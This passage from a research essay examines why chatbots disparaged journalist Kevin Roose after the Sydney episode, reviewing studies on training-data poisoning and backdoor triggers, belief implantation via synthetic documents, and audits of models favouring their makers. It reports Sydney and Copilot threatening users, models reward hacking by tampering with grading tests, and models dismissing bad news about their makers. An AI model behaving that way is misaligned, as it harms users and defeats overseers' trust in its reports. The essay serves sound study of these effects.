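The critics of February 2023 partly support his explanation, and some of their criticism concerned Roose's older work. Marx complained that Roose had already fallen for "the crypto hype", so a model could have learned to disparage Roose without training on any text about Sydney. But "the most common response" is too strong. A model's answers do not reproduce the web's average opinion of a person. If most people who mention Roose hated him and models simply repeated that opinion, plainly factual answers should be rare. Yet even the hostile answers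 in the screenshots often began with plain facts about his career.

The critics' complaint also differs from the one in the Llama rant. Marx and Defector thought Roose was credulous and had written about a text generator as if it had intentions. The complaint in the rant is that he flattered and manipulated Sydney, which is an offense only if Sydney can be wronged. Gemini's remark about sensationalism resembles the human critics' complaint, but the rant sounds much more like Sydney.

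### Imitation

Under the imitation explanation, the rant sounds like Sydney because the model was playing Sydney. Gwern, who makes the fullest case for this, argues that every article, tweet and comment about the episode helps give later models a "Sydney" concept that is easy to locate, and that to a language model Sydney is now as real as President Biden or the Easter Bunny. The grievance against Roose is then part of the role, and the model need not treat him as a threat to itself.

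Sydney was hostile to people who threatened to report it even before any journalist had covered it. According to Fortune, a user named Gupta warned the chatbot in November 2022 that its misbehavior might be reported. It replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". Text about Sydney therefore shows later models a general pattern of Sydney attacking people who expose it, not just one quarrel.

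Imitation and borrowed opinion can be hard to tell apart. Marx wrote the criticism of Roose as an interview in which "Sydney Bing" calls the column misleading, and explained in a note at the end that the conversation was not real. If a model trained on that page, its training data included a human critic's opinion presented as Sydney's.

Gwern expected models like ChatGPT and Claude to keep a hidden Sydney persona that would rarely appear in normal use. He also thought this would be hard to prove, because bringing out the persona might take so much prompting that everyone would say the prompt had created it.

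### Leading questions and selected screenshots

That objection is half of the prompt-and-selection explanation. A leading question can draw out hostility, and the text before the question can matter even more. In an essay for the AI Incident Database, McGregor compared chatbot conversations to Party Quirks, an improv game in which the host has to guess the special instructions each guest was given. Someone looking at a screenshot likewise has to guess what the chatbot was told beforehand.

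A prompt can also produce hostility toward people the model has learned nothing about. Understanding AI reports that Copilot, in its "SupremacyAGI" role, threatened a user with "pain, torture, and death". Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched the problem within days.

Selection is the other half of this explanation, and its effect can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a hostile answer about Roose 1 time in 1,000, and 5,000 people each ask once. The expected number of hostile answers is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. If five people get hostile answers and only those five send Roose screenshots, every screenshot he receives will show a hostile answer, even though 99.9 percent of the answers were not hostile.

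Suppose the chatbot is just as hostile to another columnist, but only 50 people ask about him. The chance of even one hostile answer is about 5 percent. Roose would seem to have been singled out, even though the only difference was the number of people asking. Since the Sydney story gave people a reason to ask about Roose, coverage could have caused many of the screenshots without changing any model.

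Selection explains why people see rare answers, but not the content of those answers, such as the accusation that Roose made Sydney feel "special and unique".

### Retrieval

Roose's critics have kept writing, and a chatbot with web access can find their work while it answers. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, from after the 2024 election, calls his "sucking up" to the rich and powerful backers of AI "a disgrace to journalism and human dignity". None of the Llama 3 models trained on that essay, but a chatbot that searches for his name could find it and repeat its criticism. Gwern describes a loop in which people publish a chatbot's replies and later chatbots retrieve them. Through this loop, Sydney's complaints could persist even if no model had memorized them.

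Retrieval could explain the Gemini remark and many of the readers' screenshots, but it is a poor explanation for the Llama rant, because a base model has no search tool unless somebody adds one.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation can be true, even of a single answer. Proving that the coverage reached the training data would do little to help decide between them, because the imitation explanation also depends on this and borrowed opinion can draw on the same coverage. But the explanations predict different changes in answers from one test to another.

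| Explanation | Base or assistant version | Cutoff before February 2023 | Web access off | Neutral wording | Other reporters on the Sydney story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (Roose) | Assistant too, since it speaks as an AI | No hostility over Sydney | Hostility remains | Hostility remains | Hostile to those who get credit for Sydney's fall |
| Borrowed opinion (Bjarnason) | Both, with the assistant more polite | Only older criticism remains | Hostility remains | Criticism remains | Hostile to those whom people criticized |
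| Imitation (Gwern) | Mainly base, or an assistant told to be Sydney | No specific grievance | Hostility remains | Hostility mostly disappears | Hostile to those Sydney attacked |
| Prompt and selection | More often base, which has no set manner | Little change | Little change | Hostility becomes very rare | Similar, if as many people ask in the same way |
| Retrieval | Either, if it has a search tool | Hostility remains while search is on | Hostility disappears | Hostility mostly remains | Hostile to those with critical pages high in the results |

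Switching off web access is the easiest of these tests and gives the clearest result, because only the retrieval explanation predicts that the hostility will disappear.

Comparing the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 405B is also practical, but the most likely result, an assistant milder than its base model, would fit several explanations because post-training suppresses insults in general. An assistant harsher on Roose than its base model would favor the threat explanation, because post-training teaches the model to speak as an AI.

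Benj Edwards of Ars Technica would make a good comparison with Roose. Bing called Edwards "the culprit and the enemy", according to Futurism, but Roose became much more closely identified with Sydney's fall. If a model is hostile to Edwards only when speaking as Sydney, the hostility is probably imitation. If an ordinary assistant without web access is hostile to both reporters after a neutral question, the threat explanation becomes more plausible, provided human critics hadn't treated Edwards as harshly as Roose.

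Llama 2 is the obvious choice for a model with an earlier cutoff. The page with Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives its pretraining cutoff as September 2022, before the first known forum complaint about "Sidney". The test would have to use the base version, because some of the post-training data is as recent as July 2023. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both come in a 70-billion-parameter version, which makes them easier to compare, but Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and Llama 2 on only 2 trillion. Llama 3 may therefore produce more material about any journalist, good or bad.

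Asking both models about other columnists as well would correct for much of this. If h is the share of hostile answers, the quantity to calculate is:

D = (h for Roose − h for others, in Llama 3) − (h for Roose − h for others, in Llama 2)

Suppose Llama 3 is hostile in 6 percent of answers about Roose and 2 percent of answers about other columnists, while Llama 2's figures are 3 and 2 percent. D is then (6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 percentage points. With enough answers to rule out chance, this would suggest that text from the 15 months between the two cutoffs made the newer model harsher on Roose in particular. It would not show which text was responsible, because people also wrote about Roose's other work during those months. To isolate the effect of the Sydney coverage, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

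## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers have trained otherwise identical models with and without particular kinds of text, but they have never tested coverage of Roose this way. Their experiments are relevant to each step of the process he proposed: coverage enters the training data, the model learns something about a person from it, and its tone toward that person changes. The evidence is good for the first two steps but limited for the third, where the closest study is about Chinese political leaders.

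### From web page to training data

A web page has to survive several stages of processing before a model trains on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that an outsider posts in a website's comment section. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of those pages they replaced real comments with planted ones. They then ran the copies through the software that developers of open models use to extract and filter text. Extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and the filters let through 5.5 percent of what was left:

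P(planted comment reaches training data) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13 percent of all pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in one of the collections examined. For a page that already has comments, the chance is about 4 percent (0.719 × 0.055). A single angry comment about Roose under a Sydney story would probably have disappeared, but if people posted the same complaint in a few hundred places, several copies would probably have survived.

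News text also spreads by copying. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. So a newspaper that blocks AI companies from its own site may still have its stories in the training data because others have copied them.

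Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models whose training data is secret. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them correctly. Anyone could do the same with distinctive sentences from Roose's transcript. A few correct completions would be strong evidence that a model had trained on it. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, since the models in this study failed on at least nine phrases in ten.

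### How many documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into the training data. Each bad document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a few hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

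The Sydney story could easily have produced 250 web pages that named Roose. But Souly and colleagues planted a trigger for gibberish, not an opinion. No other training text contradicts the bad documents about the trigger, whereas a few hundred pages hostile to Roose would have to compete with everything else that mentions him.

Even for gibberish, the number 250 may not be fixed. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), researchers who planted random text and sudden switches into French found that a model's sensitivity depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed. Souly and colleagues also found that a related trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

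### Facts about named people

Teaching a model a false fact about a real person is fairly easy. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 40,000 documents that all treated a false claim as true. They then continued training a finished model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on those documents (fine-tuning), treating them like pretraining text. In one set, the false claim was that Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had survived the December 2024 shooting that killed him. In another, it was that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, which she had struck down.

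Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. They asked multiple-choice and open questions, and showed the model the true and false accounts side by side to ask which was more likely. The models accepted all but the most implausible claims. A model that had trained on documents about a false law of gravity used it to solve a physics problem, but identified the true law when shown both. Warning a model that it had just learned something false only slightly weakened its belief. The result held for other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and did not weaken as the Claude models became more capable.

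In a follow-up called *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) concluded that this method often implants genuine beliefs. They also tested different versions of the documents. Those that agreed with one another and stated the claim directly worked best, while realism mattered much less. Replacing real people and institutions with invented ones didn't affect how well the model learned the fact.

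Real accounts of the Sydney episode were mostly consistent about the basic events, which a model could learn easily, but differed on whether Roose had done anything wrong.

A model may also fail to draw conclusions from a fact it has learned. The forum post *what happens when you train models on false facts* describes tests on small Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly left unrelated beliefs alone but did not always update the related ones. The threat explanation requires a longer inference than most of these, from "a reporter's story led to a chatbot's restriction" to "this reporter is a danger to something like me".

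### Becoming the chatbot in the story

The imitation explanation requires a model to act like a chatbot that it knows mostly from other people's descriptions. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) showed in *Taken out of context* that models can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, both now very old, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. When a later prompt asked for Pangolin's reply to an English question about the weather, without mentioning German, the model could answer in German.

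This failed completely when the training text repeated each description word for word, but it worked when Berglund and colleagues trained the model on 300 paraphrases of each one. Larger models did better. The models partly succeeded even when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required them to combine two facts.

Hundreds of writers described the same moody, lovesick chatbot in their own words, so the coverage of Sydney was full of paraphrases. Llama 3.1 could have learned Sydney's behavior from that coverage, even though, as Gwern points out, much of Sydney's original writing survives only in screenshots.

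In Berglund and colleagues' tests, the prompt told the model whom to play. Later researchers tested whether text about AI systems also changes a model that is speaking as itself. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues described a preliminary experiment at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They made two sets of documents, one in which Claude often reward hacks and one in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behavior without giving examples of it.

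Training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking in their largest model from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. Claude Haiku's rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent with the first set and fell to 2.9 percent with the second. The first set had no effect on one of their other models, and they don't know why. After realistic post-training, the most harmful effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, nearly vanished, and the rest became much weaker.

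The first training set had 149.9 million tokens and the second had 92.3 million. If an average news story is about 1,000 tokens long, the first set equals about 150,000 stories, and the models trained on it three times. Hu and colleagues call the use of this much text a key limitation. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, but that is still far more text than coverage of a single column would probably produce.

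In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough version of this experiment, because they varied what models learned about AI from the start of training. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9 percent of the data. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems facing a risky choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

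On scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent for the model trained without AI documents, 51 percent for the one trained with extra stories of bad AI, and 9 percent for the one trained with extra stories of good AI. On scenarios with no matching documents, the extra stories of bad AI had no effect, and both that model and the ordinary one chose the bad action 40 percent of the time. The extra stories of good AI still lowered the rate to 6 percent.

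So what people write about AI affects how a model behaves when it speaks as an AI. This supports the threat explanation's assumption that a model applies stories about AI to the character it plays. But the effect of bad stories was weak, considering that Tice and colleagues used about 7.4 million of them, or roughly 2,800 for each scenario. It also reversed after identical post-training, when the model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved somewhat better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily suppress a behavior that the model has seen often. If that is right, more coverage of Sydney could have made later assistants less like Sydney.

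Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Their error bars cover only how much the answers varied with the wording of the prompt, and not how much a second training run would have differed. The gap between 45 and 51 percent is therefore less reliable than the drop to 9 percent.

Anthropic now deliberately uses this effect to improve Claude's behavior. It trains Claude partly on synthetic documents that fit the constitution it wrote for the model, along with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. Some of the experiments behind this practice used models pretrained before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the models could not have read about the test.

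### Tone toward a named subject

None of these experiments measured whether a model became harsher about anybody. Graf and colleagues came closer, but they studied companies rather than people. They wrote short texts that favored one of two rivals, such as Airbus and Boeing or Pfizer and Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The texts made up between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then took new sentences that favored the same company as the texts, and compared the probability each model assigned to them with the probability it assigned when the names were swapped.

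The models shifted toward the planted company, and larger models were about as susceptible as smaller ones. Graf and colleagues then trained the models to follow instructions, on data without the planted texts. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. If this pattern extends to much larger models, an opinion that is obvious in a base model could be hard to detect in the assistant made from it. That would fit the Llama rant, although it wouldn't show where the opinion came from.

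The 250-document figure looks less relevant here as well. If each planted text was about 50 tokens long, even the lowest dose amounted to roughly 10,000 insertions in the largest model's training data.

For people, the best evidence comes from Waight and colleagues. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training data had included little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After standard post-training in English, each copy answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. A judge compared each answer with one from the original model and chose the one more favorable to the government.

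If training had made no difference, the new model would have won half the time. After just 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. All three sets of documents made the answers more favorable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The unscripted news covered the same events, so the difference between the two kinds of news must come from how the articles described those events.

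This experiment is good evidence that a model's tone follows the tone of its training text, as the borrowed-opinion explanation requires. It doesn't show whether a model can turn hostile toward someone whom the text describes neutrally. The experiment also made answers warmer rather than harsher, and it pooled questions about leaders with questions about institutions, so the effect on any one person's name is unknown.

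Chinese was also a favorable case for such influence. Waight and colleagues expect it to be strongest when the text is plentiful, consistently phrased, and in a language underrepresented in the training data. Criticism of Roose was in English, varied in its wording, and competed with much other English text about him.

Two other studies offer evidence about which text matters. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), researchers continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, an early language model, on partisan text. Social media posts moved its position on social issues by 1.60 points on average, and news moved it by 0.64. On economic issues, news had the larger effect. Comments and jokes about Roose may therefore have mattered as much as the articles. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models trained on liberal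 or conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less on questions further from the subjects of those conversations. By analogy, training on attacks on Roose's Sydney column should affect a model's answers about Sydney more than its answer to a general question about his career.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

A more direct approach would be to take a hostile answer and look for the training documents that led to it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does part of this for OLMo, a family of models whose complete training data is public. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest ones, and shows up to ten documents containing each. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

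Liu and colleagues used it on a fact about Seattle's Space Needle, a Tolkien-style story and a math problem. Neither they nor the other researchers discussed here traced an answer about Roose. Anyone could try this with OLMo, but only Meta has the full training data needed to try it with Llama 3.1, the model that produced the rant.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds did not necessarily cause the model's answer. If a newer OLMo model wrote "I hate Kevin Roose", the tool might find one of the many pages that quote the Llama rant. It can also miss a real source if the model changes the wording. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code and searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces but much worse than a competing method on pieces longer than 15 tokens,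 because each new name broke up the matching passage. It would have the same problem with a model that paraphrased Sydney's complaint.

Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how much more or less probable an answer would become if one training document counted slightly more:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Each g is a gradient, a list of the small changes to the model's weights that would most affect how well it predicts that text. H describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. The influence is large and positive when learning the document would push the weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, so a document can score highly without sharing any phrases with the answer. The method requires computing a gradient for every candidate document, which Liu and colleagues consider unworkable for trillions of tokens. Meta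 could still use it on a few thousand pages that mention both Roose and Sydney, and compare their scores with those of other pages about Roose.

### An experiment with an invented reporter

None of the studies above trained a model on coverage of a journalist and then measured the model's tone toward that journalist. This experiment would be fairly simple, and an invented journalist would be a better subject than Roose because the model would not already have been trained on text about that person.

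Suppose a reporter named Ilse Marrowby publishes a disturbing conversation with a chatbot named Fennick, and Fennick's maker shuts it down. Researchers would take the base version of an OLMo model, search its training data to make sure that neither name occurs there, and continue the training of separate copies on four sets of documents:

- neutral reports of what happened
- the same reports with quotations in which Fennick accuses Marrowby of manipulation
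- the same reports with the same accusations, word for word, from human columnists
- unrelated text of the same length

About 10,000 documents per set would be reasonable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used that many to teach each of 25 models one false fact. The first three sets should mention Marrowby equally often and include neutral stories about a second invented reporter, Jonas Pellworth, whose article led to a toaster recall.

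All copies would then get the same post-training. In the main test, the researchers would ask each copy a neutral question, such as "What do you think of the journalist Ilse Marrowby?", with no web access. They would repeat the test with the instruction "You are Fennick", with a leading question, and with a critical article in the prompt. Raters who didn't know which copy had written an answer would decide whether it was hostile.

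| Outcome | Explanation it would favor |
|---|---|
| After neutral reports, the assistant is hostile to Marrowby but not to Pellworth | Threat |
| The assistant is hostile only after reports with human criticism | Borrowed opinion |
| After reports with Fennick's complaints, the model is hostile mainly when it speaks as Fennick | Imitation |
| All four copies are hostile after a leading question and almost never after a neutral one | Prompt and selection |
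| Even the copy with unrelated text is hostile once it has a critical article in its prompt | Retrieval |

Several of these could happen at once. The most interesting result might be an ordinary assistant that became hostile after training on Fennick's complaints but not after training on the same words from columnists. Since only the source would differ, this would suggest that the model gave extra weight to a chatbot's side of the story. That would support Roose's theory even if neutral reports had no effect.

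The version with human criticism also serves as a check on the experiment, because Waight and colleagues' results suggest that it should change the model's tone. If it doesn't, probably either the training text included too little of the criticism or post-training removed the effect. In that case, a lack of hostility after neutral reports would not be evidence that those reports have no effect.

The number of answers needed is modest. Suppose that 2 percent of answers are hostile after unrelated text and 10 percent after one of the other sets. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the usual approximation is:

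n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 135

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. With 135 independent answers per version, one group should produce about 3 hostile answers and the other 13 or 14. The approximation somewhat underestimates the sample needed when counts are this small, and an exact test would need about 160 answers per version. Comparing all three sets of coverage with the unrelated text also creates three chances for a false positive, and a standard correction for that raises 135 to about 180. Any of these samples would take minutes to collect.

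Doing enough training runs is harder than asking enough questions. A thousand answers from one copy measure that copy's hostility precisely, but another copy trained on the same documents in a different order might be more or less hostile. If copies of the same version typically differed from their average by 4 percentage points, the gap between one copy of each version would have a standard error of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points. That is too close to the 8-point difference the experiment is meant to detect, and asking more questions would not reduce it. Training five copies per version would reduce it to about 2.5 points. Souly and colleagues trained three copies of each of their models, which would be a bare minimum here.

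Twenty training runs from scratch would take 400,000 chip-hours, based on the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues report for one run. Continuing the training of an existing model takes far less compute, but it probably exaggerates the effect. When Tice and colleagues added their synthetic documents only near the end of training, the base models changed more than when the documents were spread throughout. The Sydney coverage was presumably scattered among trillions of other tokens. A positive result from continued training would show that coverage can make a model hostile to a reporter. A smaller number of runs from scratch could then test whether a realistic amount of coverage is enough.

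A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might just be too small. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better at acting on descriptions, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than ten times the size of the largest OLMo 2 model.

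## Audits of how deployed models judge people and bad news

In an audit, researchers ask finished models the same questions many times and compare the answers. This can show whether the models people use treat one subject worse than another, though unlike a training experiment, it cannot show which text caused an answer. Researchers have audited how models judge companies, politicians, news outlets and celebrities. None of the audits discussed here compares reporters who exposed a misbehaving chatbot with reporters who didn't, so they are only indirect evidence about Roose's case. The closest one tests whether models are more lenient about bad news when it concerns the companies that made them.

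### Bad news about a model's own maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models, three each from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the tests, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterward.

The researchers began with 5,653 items from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, dated from April 2024 to April 2026. A language model rated how damaging each item was and grouped reports of the same event. Four experts in AI policy and journalism suggested stories it had missed. The final set contained 206 negative stories. Roose's Sydney column is too old to be among them. The researchers excluded Microsoft because too few of its models were available.

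Each story went into 25 prompt templates. Some were plain, such as a request for a summary. Others asked whether to boycott the company, quit a job there or replace its leaders. A few pushed the model toward a particular answer, for example by suggesting that the story sounded worse than it was. Four templates asked about the article's author, including "Do you think the person who wrote this is trustworthy and fair?"

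A second model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness, and the average of the three measured how favorable the answer was to the company. For the question about trustworthiness, the content score was highest if the answer called the writer untrustworthy or unfair, so an attack on a reporter would have counted as favorable to the company.

Raw averages would mislead, because some companies' scandals are worse than others and some models are milder about everything. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

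Y = μ + α(model) + β(story) + γ(judge) + ν(template) + θ(company) × χ + ε

Y is the favorability score and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model, story, judge and template, and ε is what remains unexplained. χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, so θ measures how much more favorable a company's models are toward that company. Suppose Meta's models averaged 2.8 on stories about Meta and 2.4 on the rest. If other companies' models showed the same gap on the same stories, then Meta's stories were milder, and θ for Meta would be zero.

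To find out how large θ could get by chance, they fitted the equation without it, shuffled the unexplained remainders among comparable answers, and estimated θ again. They did this a million times and corrected the results for testing seven companies at once.

| Company | θ | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
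| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A θ of 1 would mean that a model totally favors its maker and totally disfavors everyone else. On the five-point scale, xAI's figure is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14. The results for the first four companies are far too strong to be due to chance. The other three show no clear effect.

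The judges did not favor their own makers, and adjusting for stories newer than a model's training cutoff barely changed the results. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest and most capable model showed the least. Finke and Casper can't tell whether this is progress, coincidence or a sign that newer models recognize when they are being tested.

A keyword search flagged doubts about whether the story was real in 22 percent of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9 percent of their answers about other companies. Bing had similarly dismissed Edwards's article about it as untrue. There is some reason for a model to doubt news from after its training cutoff, but that reason would also apply to recent news about its maker's rivals.

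The two later models quoted criticizing Roose, Gemini and Llama, come from Google and Meta, whose models showed no such loyalty. Most of the audited models are newer than those answers, but the audit included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant from 2024. Its estimate was −0.026, so if anything it was slightly harder on Meta than on other companies. Loyalty to Google or Meta would also be an unlikely reason to attack Roose, since his column had embarrassed their competitors.

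We could learn more from the four questions about authors, but Finke and Casper pooled them with the other 21. The published answers are labeled by template, so anyone could analyze those four separately. The result would still be a rough guide, because the prompts gave the article's title, date, web address and text but had no separate line for the writer's name. The models were mostly judging an article they had just read, whereas the readers who wrote to Roose had asked about a name.

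### Sympathy for AI in general

The threat explanation requires a model from one company to side with a chatbot from another. *Corporate Loyalty* could not have detected this kind of loyalty, because if a model defended every AI company equally, its mildness would be counted in α and θ would be zero.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, also looked for bias toward a model's maker. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years, and only the company's name changed between prompts. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. OpenAI's models had shown a small bias in Finke and Casper's audit, so a model can appear biased toward its maker on one task and neutral on another.

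Another of their tests comes closer to a reporter's situation. The user shared a tweet by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, and asked how likely such models were to lead to artificial general intelligence. The tweet tagged a different AI company each time. The results were similar: two Claude models leaned toward Anthropic, and Gemini leaned against Google. But Betley and colleagues varied the company, not the critic, and never asked the models what they thought of Marcus, which is the more relevant question here.

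Their third test shows how a model can be biased without insulting anyone. A user choosing between a dull but better-paid job and an interesting one asked for relevant research. When the dull job was at Anthropic, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how employees can reshape their jobs. Only 15 percent did when the user would have been leaving Anthropic. Similarly, a chatbot could disparage a reporter by mentioning real criticism of him more often than real criticism of his colleagues. Gemini's remark about Roose's sensationalism might be an example, but a single answer isn't enough to tell.

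The best evidence that models generally favor AI comes from Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups, and AI usually ranked first when it appeared in the recommendations. When they changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a closely matched AI one, the predicted salary rose by about 10 percent. This bias is real, but it is weak evidence that models dislike a journalist, because a model could pick up optimism about AI jobs from enthusiastic career articles without learning to see anyone as an enemy of AI.

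### Scoring opinions of named people

The work on named people is more useful for its methods than for its results. In an early example, *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) told six models about plans such as promoting a politician on social media, and scored each reply +1 for praise, 0 for neutrality and −1 for criticism. He paired each plan to support someone with one to oppose the same person, and reversed the sign of the opposing plans' scores before averaging.

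Pairing the plans cancels out reactions that have nothing to do with the name. One plan was to give an uncle the silent treatment because he supports the politician. A model that disapproves of the silent treatment will score −1 on both that plan and its counterpart. Reversing the sign of the second score makes the average zero. Without the pairing, the model would seem to dislike every politician.

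Peterson tested 398 world leaders this way and found no sign that models favored leaders from their makers' countries. His test of news outlets is more relevant to Roose's case. The models at first seemed biased against right-leaning outlets. Peterson then accounted for reliability ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the firm whose ratings Bing had misreported to Piltch. In most models, reliability explained the scores much better than politics did, though politics still mattered in Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

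An audit of how chatbots describe reporters could go wrong in the same way. If chatbots describe Roose more harshly than they describe a columnist whom nobody criticizes, the reason could be human criticism of his other work, such as his writing on cryptocurrency, rather than the Sydney story.

Models also differ in how often they praise or criticize the user. On the news questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 88 percent of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 35 percent. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model balances praise and criticism or that it rarely offers either.

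In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to "Tell me about" each of 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. This question is much closer to what an ordinary user would type, and it doesn't mention opinions, so any slant has to come from the model. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also compared each description with Wikipedia to catch cases where a model had confused one person with another, as Copilot apparently did with Bernklau.

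The models included the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B and an experimental Gemini from November 2024, so this method could have been used on models closely related to both chatbots soon after Roose's column. Journalists were among the occupations, but Buyl and colleagues included only people with Wikipedia summaries in all six languages, which few newspaper columnists have. Their main findings concern politics, such as differences between American and Chinese models.

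Another approach is to change only the name in a sentence. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had 16 models label sentences that contained enough information to settle the answer, whoever the sentence was about. One said that financial disclosures had revealed somebody's undisclosed business ties. They inserted 984 politicians in turn and calculated:

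δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here, s is a sentence's score when it names one politician, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that sentence's scores across all the politicians. A δ of −1 means that the name alone made the model's label one standard deviation less favorable than average. The same formula would work for reporters, with sentences about corrections, sources and scoops.

Elbouanani and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of names, while larger size increased it. This fits what little is known about the Llama rant, which very probably came from a huge model without that training. But the largest models they tested were far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the models were labeling sentences, which is not much like writing a tirade.

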